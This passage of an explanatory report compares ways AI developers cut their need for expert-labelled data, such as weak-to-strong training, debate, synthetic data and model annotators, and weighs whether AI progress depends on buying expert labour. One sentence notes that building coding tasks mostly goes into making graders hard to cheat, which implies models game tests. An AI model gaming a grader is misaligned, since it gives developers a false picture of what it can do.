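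### Weak supervisors and debate

If nobody can grade reliably, a developer can train a strong model on labels from a weaker supervisor, either a person or a smaller model, and hope that it learns the task without learning the supervisor's mistakes. This is called weak-to-strong training. It can work because the strong model may already have most of the knowledge and need the labels mainly to learn which task to do. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) by training GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. With an adjustment that let GPT-4 rely more on its own confident answers, it performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks, which was far better than its supervisor but below its own full ability.

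As with other graders, random mistakes do less harm than systematic ones, which the strong model may learn along with the task.

Debate uses two strong models to help a weaker judge choose between answers. Each model argues for a different answer and tries to expose flaws in the other's case. Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested this in 2024 with questions about a text that only the debaters could see. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Weaker models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%, according to the summary reproduced by Amplify Partners.

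The set-up suited debate because one of the two answers was right and the debaters could quote the text to prove it. A debate about the bicarbonate dose might work as well if one side could cite a published guideline that a lay judge could look up. But if both models treat the doubtful base deficit as correct, neither will challenge it. Debate also can't reveal a hospital's unwritten habits if neither model has information about them.

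### Expanding a small set of expert examples

A model can turn a few examples written by experts into a much larger set of synthetic data. From the bicarbonate case, it might write versions with different patient weights and blood results, then calculate a new dose for each. Experts then check a sample of the variations.

In an April 2025 episode of the podcast Unsupervised Learning, *CEO of Cohere Aidan Gomez on Scaling Limits Emerging*, Gomez explained the appeal of synthetic data (about 14 minutes in). According to an automatic summary of the recording on TubeGraph, he said that a developer could teach a model to chat by collecting data from 100,000 average people, but couldn't find 100,000 doctors to teach it medicine. The developer could instead get lessons from 100 doctors and generate a thousand times as much similar data. According to another TubeGraph summary, he added that an "overwhelming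 majority" of the data Cohere generates for new models is synthetic.

Expanding the 100 doctors' work a thousandfold would produce as many examples as 100,000 doctors writing at the same rate, but not as much knowledge. If none of the 100 has treated a rare disease, the new examples probably won't teach the model how to treat it. An error in an original can also spread to all its variations. And a small change to a case can change the right answer. If a new version gives the patient kidney failure, the old treatment plan may no longer be safe. Gomez said that filtering out bad examples is much easier in code and mathematics, where a program can check the results, though he thought it was possible elsewhere too.

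Wu, Moraffah and colleagues (2025), in *Active Domain Knowledge Acquisition with 100-Dollar Budget*, generated questions from existing expert writing. They had GPT-4o write five questions with answers for each of a set of 2024 medical papers on sepsis and cancer, then removed the questions that Llama 2 7B, an old open model, could already answer. This left 48,219 questions. Two researchers with biomedical training rated a random sample of 100 at an average of 3.85 out of 5. Checking the sample took very little expert time, though experts had spent years on the research behind the papers. With that average rating, many of the questions could still be flawed.

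Mixing in some human work can limit the harm from synthetic data. According to Amplify Partners, OpenAI trained its image generator DALL·E 3 mostly on synthetic captions but kept a small percentage written by people, which helped prevent the model from learning the quirks of the synthetic ones.

### Sending experts only the cases that need them

Experts waste time on cases that a model can already handle. Wu and colleagues tried to avoid this by choosing the most useful questions and the best person to answer each. Their program used experts' publications to estimate which questions each expert could answer, and favoured questions that differed from those already picked. The researchers then spent a $100 budget on answers from one doctor and four PhD students, at 10 to 50 cents each.

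After training on these answers, Llama 2 7B answered 15.2% of the test questions adequately, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo. It had started from zero, because the test left out anything it could already answer. The best rival method reached 12.5%, and choosing questions and experts at random on the same budget reached 7.5%, about half the score of careful selection.

The $100 was hypothetical, however, because the experts did the work as part of their salaried jobs and the researchers assigned the prices. At $85 an hour, 10 cents buys about four seconds of an expert's time. At that rate, $100 would buy only 14 five-minute answers. The experiment is evidence that choosing questions and experts well helps, but it doesn't show how much expertise $100 can buy.

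Disagreement between models is another way to find the cases that need an expert. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on transcripts of mathematics tutoring. Two education experts with doctorates had developed written rules for labelling what tutors say as one of 29 teaching moves, or none. They had spent six months refining the rules, working roughly 300 hours each by their own estimate.

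The researchers went back to the experts' first draft and had six models from different companies use it to label 6,595 remarks. They measured disagreement about each remark as

$$D = -\frac{\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c}{\log_2 6}$$

where *p*<sub>c</sub> is the share of models that chose label *c*. *D* is 0 if all six agree and 1 if they choose six different labels. If three choose one label and three another, it is 0.39, and if they split evenly between three labels, it is 0.61.

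The experts then labelled 120 contested remarks and explained their choices, without seeing the models' labels. GPT 5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, used the explanations to rewrite the rules. The researchers also tried having experts edit a model's rewrite or answer a model's questions about the rules. To compare the resulting rules, they had the six models apply each version to 4,032 new remarks and measured how often the models' combined labels matched the experts'.

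| Version of the rules | Time per expert | Match with experts' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' first draft | Not counted | 53.4% |
| Rewritten by a model alone | None | 53.1% |
| Experts edited a model's rewrite (best version) | 0.9 hours | 53.7% |
| Experts answered a model's questions (best version) | 3.0 hours | 60.5% |
| Experts labelled and explained contested cases | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Experts' final version after six months | About 300 hours | 57.8% |

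Less than three hours of each expert's time therefore produced better rules than six months of work. But these experts had already finished the six months of work when the experiment began, so their explanations drew on what they had learned. An expert new to the material might do much worse in three hours. Also, a model wrote the better rules, and its wording may have been easier for other models to apply.

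The experiment suggests that the form of the experts' work matters, since editing a model's draft achieved almost nothing, while explaining real decisions helped a lot. It doesn't show that disagreement was a good way to pick the cases, because the experts never explained randomly chosen ones for comparison.

Disagreement also can't reveal mistakes that all the models share. On the ten labels that caused the least disagreement, the first draft scored only 0.66, where 1 is a perfect match. A developer who sent experts only the contested cases would miss many of those errors, so it would make sense to include some on which the models agree.

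### Models in place of expert annotators

The most drastic way to use fewer experts is to have models do all the labelling. Tseng and colleagues tested this in August 2025 and found that models' labels matched experts' about 69% of the time on average, but the results varied widely. The best result on contract clauses was 86.5%, while no model without extended reasoning exceeded 47.5% on court decisions. Prompting models to reason step by step lowered their average scores by 0.4 to 1.7 points.

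Discussion among three models improved accuracy, but less than it could have. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely changed its first answer, even when another model had the right one.

More recent models come closer to experts on some judgements. In the test on cancer papers, *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* found that models rated the strength of a paper's evidence much as experts did. But when listing a paper's limitations, the models tended to repeat each other, while the experts raised complementary points. Replacing three experts with three models could therefore lose some of the benefit of asking more than one person.

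The fullest recent comparison of quality and price concerns a task that needs little expertise. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues had crowd workers, students, a model and an expert label 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews. In the easier version of the task, labellers recorded whether a sentence praised or criticised things such as the food, service or prices. In the harder version, they also marked the exact phrase the opinion was about. The researchers then trained the same small Llama model on each set of labels and scored it out of 100 on new sentences.

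| Source of the labels | Score, easier task | Score, harder task | Cost per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 85.6 | 65.5 | About £0.41 for three people |
| Students | 85.7 | 69.3 | Paid in course credit |
| Gemma 3 27B, an open model | 84.9 | 66.2 | At most about $0.0025 |
| Expert | 86.4 | 71.5 | No figure |

On the easier task, the source of the labels hardly mattered, and the model was more than a hundred times cheaper than the crowd workers. But Donhauser and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.2 Pro, a leading commercial model, would have cost about $0.36 per sentence, not much less than the crowd workers.

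The expert's labels were clearly better on the harder task, probably because the expert knew the rules well and applied them carefully. The expert, a PhD student experienced in this kind of labelling, reviewed existing labels and changed or removed about 7% of them. This advantage didn't come from knowledge of restaurants, whereas a doctor's advantage over a crowd worker on the bicarbonate question comes from medical knowledge. These prices don't show what it would cost to replace that knowledge.

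The results also offer some support for training on weak labels. On the harder task, the crowd workers' labels scored only about 32 out of 100 for agreement with each other, but the model trained on their majority vote still reached 65.5, so many of their mistakes must have cancelled out. Gemma's labels were much more consistent across repeated attempts, with an agreement score of about 90, but they were less useful than the students' labels for training this model.

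Across all these methods, developers reduce their need for experts most in marking answers correct or incorrect, and least in supplying job knowledge. Someone who does the job has to put that knowledge into words before a program or model can use it.

| Method | Correctness | Taste | Job knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that check answers | Saves nearly all marking where a program can test the answer | Saves almost nothing | Saves routine checks of files and records |
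| Models that apply expert rubrics | Saves most marking, but not writing the rubric | Saves some marking if experts can describe what they like | Saves marking once the rubric includes the job's requirements |
| Models that write rubrics | Saves drafting if there is a reliable reference answer | Saves little | Saves little, since unwritten habits are missing |
| AI feedback from principles | Saves simple checks, but few specialist ones | Saves many comparisons | Saves little |
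| AI critics | Saves time spent looking for errors | Saves little | Saves little |
| Weak-to-strong training | Saves some accurate labels if mistakes are mostly random | May save some comparisons | Saves little if the model lacks the knowledge |
| Debate | Saves some specialist judgement if the judge can check the evidence | Saves little | Saves little unless the knowledge is in writing |
| Synthetic expansion | Saves writing examples, especially if a program can filter them | Saves writing more examples of a known style | Spreads what experts supplied, but adds nothing new |
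| Selective use of experts | Saves time on cases that models handle well | Saves some comparisons | Saves repetition, but not the difficult decisions |
| Models as annotators | Saves simple labelling and some specialist labelling | Saves simple judgements about opinions | Saves work only where written guidelines are complete |

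## Whether AI progress depends on buying more expert labour

If programs and models can do most of the marking, developers may be able to keep improving their models without buying much more expert time. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, doubts this. He argues that models learn so inefficiently that each skill takes hundreds of experts, and that better data explains most of their progress. (This Patel hosts an interview podcast and did not co-write the SemiAnalysis article on environments.) Depue also thinks data limits progress, and expects developers to spend more than $100 billion a year on it by 2030. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks data from experts has mattered much less. He debated Patel in an August 2026 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Ryan Greenblatt*.

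### How much data a skill takes

Patel starts from sample efficiency, meaning how few examples a learner needs to become competent. He estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million words before adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. He calls this close to a million-fold difference, which is true at the upper end of that token range, but at 10 trillion tokens the difference is about 50,000-fold.

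One objection is that evolution did much of a person's training before birth. Patel replies that a leading model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) fill terabytes, while the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, far too little to store their equivalent.

Another objection is that larger models learn more from each example, so the gap might close as models grow. Patel answers it with a formula from the Chinchilla paper, a 2022 study of how a model's prediction error, *L*, falls as developers add parameters, *N*, and training text, *D*:

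$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*E*, *A*, *B*, *α* and *β* are constants. An infinitely large model would remove the middle term but leave the last one, so it would still need a lot of text. With the paper's exponents (0.34 and 0.28), it could match a model of the most economical size with about 8.5 times less text, which Patel rounds to 10. But developers now train on up to 100 times the formula's optimal amount of text per parameter, because small models are cheaper to run. By the same formula, an infinitely large model could match a model trained on that much text with about 200 times less. That would still leave a gap of at least 250-fold between models and people.

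Nobody pays experts to write most of that text, but reinforcement learning can't help when a model never succeeds at a task, so Patel argues that people have to show it how. He also argues that a model needs far more demonstrations than a person does, since a programmer doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language. He cites job listings for people who turn old documents into polished Word files, and estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts to write examples and rubrics and explain their reasoning.

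Hundreds of experts may do only a modest amount of work in total. At ten hours each, 2,000 tasks take 20,000 hours, or ten years of full-time work for one person. Two hundred people working 11 hours a week could finish them in about nine weeks. Mercor's corporate-law model improved a lot with nearly 2,000 tasks, but it was still well short of competence.

The number of experts needed depends mostly on how many separate skills there are. The Mercor map of the US economy lists 923 occupations and 18,797 tasks. At 200 experts each, the occupations would require about 185,000 people and the tasks about 3.8 million. Polishing a Word file sounds more like a task than an occupation, so Patel's estimate implies the larger figure unless practice at one task also improves a model at others.

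### Knowledge that nobody has recorded

Depue is more concerned about information missing from models' training data than about how efficiently models learn. He estimates that there are about 300 trillion tokens of useful public text and thinks developers will soon exhaust them. They are also running out of hard, gradable tasks from the web. Much of the remaining information is in company archives or in people's heads. He expects it to become more valuable as models improve, because a system that does 99% of a job still needs a person to work with it, and the data for the last 1% could remove that need.

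Depue is confident that models would be as good at accounting, and at many medical and legal tasks, as they are at software if AI developers had as much data for those fields. But programmers also write tests that AI developers can run to grade a model's attempts cheaply. Even a million more legal documents wouldn't provide a similar test for contracts.

Models need experts partly because they learn inefficiently and partly because they lack information that experts have. If models learned as efficiently as people, one expert might be able to teach what now takes hundreds, but someone would still have to supply any procedure that nobody has written down. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) relies on models becoming this efficient. It predicts that AI systems will automate AI research, then discover a learning method that needs no more data than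 a person does. Developers could then collect the data for most jobs in a few months.

If AI research were automated soon enough, spending $100 billion a year on experts would be unnecessary. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads this automation as the core of Anthropic's business plan. But Forethought accepts that a shortage of data could delay it too. Training a model to do AI research may require recordings of researchers' screens, or practice tasks for most parts of their work.

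### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt estimates that AI progress would be less than 25% slower if each company held its spending on data made or labelled by human experts at about $100 million a year. At worst, four years of progress would take five years and four months. The figure is his judgement, and he doesn't derive it from a model or experiment.

At $1,000 per task, a budget of $100 million a year would still buy 100,000 tasks. That is enough for 2,000 tasks in each of 50 occupations, but only about 108 in each if spread over all 923. A company could therefore keep improving its models at chosen kinds of work under Greenblatt's cap, but it couldn't come close to the coverage Depue wants.

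The cap might sharply reduce spending by the largest buyers. In *The Data Factory* (2025), an interview with Manu Sharma, chief executive of the data vendor Labelbox, the host of The Cognitive Revolution says Sharma claims that every leading Western lab spends over $1 billion a year on training data. That seems high for 2025. Five such labs would have spent more than $5 billion, over twice the known combined revenue of Surge, Scale and Mercor around that time, though labs also spend on their own data teams.

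Greenblatt's main reason is that developers spend far more on computing and researchers than on data. In the Dwarkesh Podcast debate, he said they spend 10 or 20 times as much on computing as on data. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, SpaceX's prospectus records a computing agreement with Anthropic worth $1.25 billion a month. That one contract comes to $15 billion a year, about twice Depue's estimate of what all data vendors take in.

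Patel replied that oil makes up only about 1.5% of the economy, but the economy would stop without it. He is right that something essential can account for a small share of spending. But Greenblatt's cap would limit expert data, not remove it, and an economy that lost some of its oil would find substitutes for part of what it lost. If expert data were as hard to replace as oil, competition among developers should also be driving up experts' pay, but Dzieza's interviews suggest that pay has often fallen, at least outside the rarest specialties.

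Greenblatt also argues that AI is especially good at speeding up data production. He thinks training environments have improved since 2024 mainly because developers know better what to build and use models to build it. Foody's report that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on employees' salaries fits this view. But those salaries cover about 400 employees and exclude contractors, whom Mercor pays a total of about $3.6 million a year for each employee it has. Unless its average salary is above $1.2 million, Mercor still spends more on experts than on AI.

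Mechanize's work also suggests that people remain hard to replace. The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up* relays a report that one Mechanize engineer takes about a week to build each coding task. Most of that time goes into making the grader fair, consistent and hard to cheat. Patel cited the Google deal, which by then had a reported price of nearly $2 billion, as evidence of how much developers value expert data. But Google would be paying for 35 people who are good at designing tasks, and Greenblatt counts that skill as research. He accepts that better-designed data matters but doubts the value of hiring more and more people to produce it.

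Greenblatt's next reason is that most labelling takes decent judgement and doesn't require knowing more than the model. The *RubricBench* experiment supports him, since it mostly showed the value of careful annotators rather than specialists. But careful annotators without specialist knowledge could still accept the bicarbonate overdose. Sharma argues that only an expert can properly judge a model's finer weaknesses, and his company's most sought-after specialists earn more than $250,000 a year. Customers probably wouldn't fund such pay if lower-paid people could do all the work. Greenblatt may still be right about most labelling hours, but the few that need a specialist can include the most dangerous errors.

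### Mathematics, cybersecurity and transfer between fields

Greenblatt's remaining reason is transfer, in which training in one field improves a model in others. He notes that Anthropic doesn't seem to hire many mathematicians or security experts to label data, but its models are good at both subjects and getting better. Depue instead attributes success in these subjects to focused data collection. When he wrote, he thought OpenAI was well ahead in mathematics and Anthropic in cybersecurity because each had dedicated teams gathering high-quality text and building custom tasks and environments.

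Both can be right. A proof checker can mark mathematics, and a program can test whether an attack has broken into a computer system. A small team of researchers could therefore make many useful tasks without hiring hundreds of outside experts. Data would then explain the progress, as Depue says, but expert labour wouldn't. Neither writer says how many specialists worked on these tasks or how much they cost. Progress in mathematics and computer security is also weak evidence about law or psychiatry, where a program can check much less.

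In the Dwarkesh Podcast debate, Greenblatt said it was hard to find a mental task at which models hadn't improved greatly between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Mythos. This is weak evidence of transfer, because developers were buying data in many fields during the same years. He gave a more specific example from programming, where a model can learn about as much about a large, unfamiliar program in an hour as a person learns in a few weeks, though it still knows less than someone who has worked on the program for two years. He expects models to pick up other jobs in the same way, without having trained on them.

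Patel doubted this kind of learning would go far enough. He said a brilliant new graduate put in charge of negotiating with Iran wouldn't know what to do. Greenblatt thought a fast learner with time to practise and talk to people would do a fairly good job. But talking to people who know the work also uses expert labour. The employer would supply that labour after buying the model, so it wouldn't appear in a developer's data budget.

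*On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Ryan Greenblatt*, a commentary on the debate, disputes what it takes to be Patel's premise, that AI learns to do something only from examples of that same thing. It is hard to decide what counts as the same thing. A model that practises on computer code may learn to read long files carefully and apply that skill to tax records, but the practice probably won't teach it to remember to warn Anna that her tax break will expire.

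The evidence is mixed on whether training a model in one field improves it in others. Foody says that Mercor's corporate-law model also improved on GDPval, which covers many other occupations. Forethought, which expects very fast AI progress, still judges that what models learn through reinforcement learning carries over only to a fairly limited extent.

### Does better data explain most progress?

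Patel also cites an Epoch AI finding that open models trail the best closed ones by only four months. Open-model developers can't see a leading lab's training methods, but they can ask its model questions and train on the answers, which is called distillation. Patel concludes that data must be the main driver of progress, since these developers would otherwise find it harder to catch up.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because fast catching up shows that abilities are easy to copy, whatever produced them. A model's answers reflect everything that made it good, so a follower could copy part of an improvement by collecting answers, even if the improvement came from a secret training method. Followers can also learn from published research and hire people from leading labs.

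Patel's view of how well distillation works also conflicts with Depue's view that private data will give each lab a lasting advantage. If Patel is right, a lab that pays thousands of experts will soon share much of the benefit with competitors that paid none. The leaders would still need the experts but would have less reason to spend $100 billion on them.

Patel and Jerry Han, a college student, tested the role of data more directly in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published method for building models and a public collection of text, then trained small models using different combinations of method and text. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice. Better text cut the computing needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12.0, while better methods cut it by a factor of 3.7.

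The largest of these runs used about one thirty-thousandth as much computing as GPT-3. Patel and Han warn that careful selection of text may matter less for large models, and that many improvements in method work only at large scale. More importantly, they didn't test data made by experts. Most of their collections were different selections from the same archive of web pages, so the gains came from better filtering. Greenblatt had made this distinction in the debate before the results came out. He counts better filtering as research, which can improve a model without anyone paying doctors or lawyers to write examples.

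### How many experts $100 billion would buy

Depue's forecast implies that spending on data will grow from roughly $7 billion to $100 billion in four years, or about 1.9-fold a year. At $100 an hour and 2,000 hours a year, a full-time expert costs $200,000 a year. The table also shows the numbers if two-thirds of the money reaches the experts, which is about the share Mercor pays them now.

| | $7 billion a year | $100 billion a year |
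|---|---|---|
| Full-time experts, before vendors' margins | 35,000 | 500,000 |
| Full-time experts, if they receive two-thirds | 23,000 | 333,000 |
| People needed for that work at 11 hours a week | 82,000 | 1.2 million |

The experts' share may shrink. According to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, Mercor expects its gross margin to rise from 33% to 56% by 2030. If the remaining 44% of Depue's $100 billion went to experts, it would pay for 220,000 full-time jobs. His total also includes licensing private archives and buying companies for their data, so the number of jobs would be lower still.

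Growth of 1.9-fold a year is slower than Mercor's recent growth, but fast growth is much easier for one vendor than for the whole industry. Mercor's plans only partly support the forecast. Depue expects AI labs to do the spending, but Mercor expects makers of foundation models to supply less than a third of its revenue by 2030, down from 91%. It is looking to start-ups and large businesses for much of its growth.

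If 1.2 million part-time experts were divided equally among the 923 US occupations, each occupation would have to supply about 1,300. Large occupations such as software engineering, accounting, law and nursing could spare that many, because each employs hundreds of thousands of people or more in the US. General medicine probably could too, but at a higher price. Some radiologists earn $375 an hour, and at that rate the same budget would buy only about a quarter as many hours.

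Small specialties could not supply enough experts if developers divided the work equally among fields. An equal share would take a quarter of US specialists in allergy and immunology, and nearly half of the roughly 2,700 people who would have earned US doctorates in virology over 30 years at the 2024 rate. Recruiting abroad would help, and developers wouldn't divide the work equally in practice. Number theory is just as small, but proof-checking software can do much of the marking there. The worst shortages are likely in small fields where someone has to treat a patient or run an experiment to find out whether an answer is right.

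### Who has a financial interest

Patel has invested in Mechanize, according to *Announcing Mechanize Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), so he stands to gain if developers come to share his view. Foody and Sharma sell expert labour, and Labelbox sponsored the programme that interviewed Sharma.

Depue describes data vendors as a good investment if AI reaches human ability but a bad one if it goes far beyond, because developers may then no longer need human data. He has also returned to OpenAI, a large buyer of data, to start a small team pursuing AI far beyond human ability, an effort described as an "incredibly high-risk bet" in Briefly's *A star OpenAI engineer says he's starting a new team*. Greenblatt has no obvious stake in data sales, though his organisation's safety work becomes more urgent if AI progress can speed up without waiting for human experts.

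### What would settle the dispute

During the Dwarkesh Podcast debate, Greenblatt suggested comparing two models. One would be trained with today's best methods, text from the internet and very few experts, and the other with the methods of 2024 and a huge number of experts. He expects the first model to do quite well. But the models would differ in both methods and number of experts, so the test couldn't measure what additional experts would add to today's methods.

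A better test would give two teams copies of the same model, the same methods and the same computing power, but give one team $100 million for expert data and the other $1 billion. Professionals would then mark both models' work without knowing which model had produced it, including work from occupations that neither team had bought data for. If the cheaper model made at least three-quarters of the other's gains, Greenblatt's estimate would look about right. If the expensive model was far ahead, but only in occupations its experts had covered, the result would support Patel and Depue.

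A developer could run a cheaper test with data it already owns, by leaving the expert tasks for some occupations out of training and measuring how much the model still improves at those occupations' work. Outsiders can watch spending. If developers stopped increasing their spending on experts and models kept improving just as fast at work that programs can't check, that would seriously weaken Depue's case. Continued growth in spending would be weaker evidence for him, because a company that pays $15 billion a year under one computing contract can afford a lot of expert data that helps only a little.
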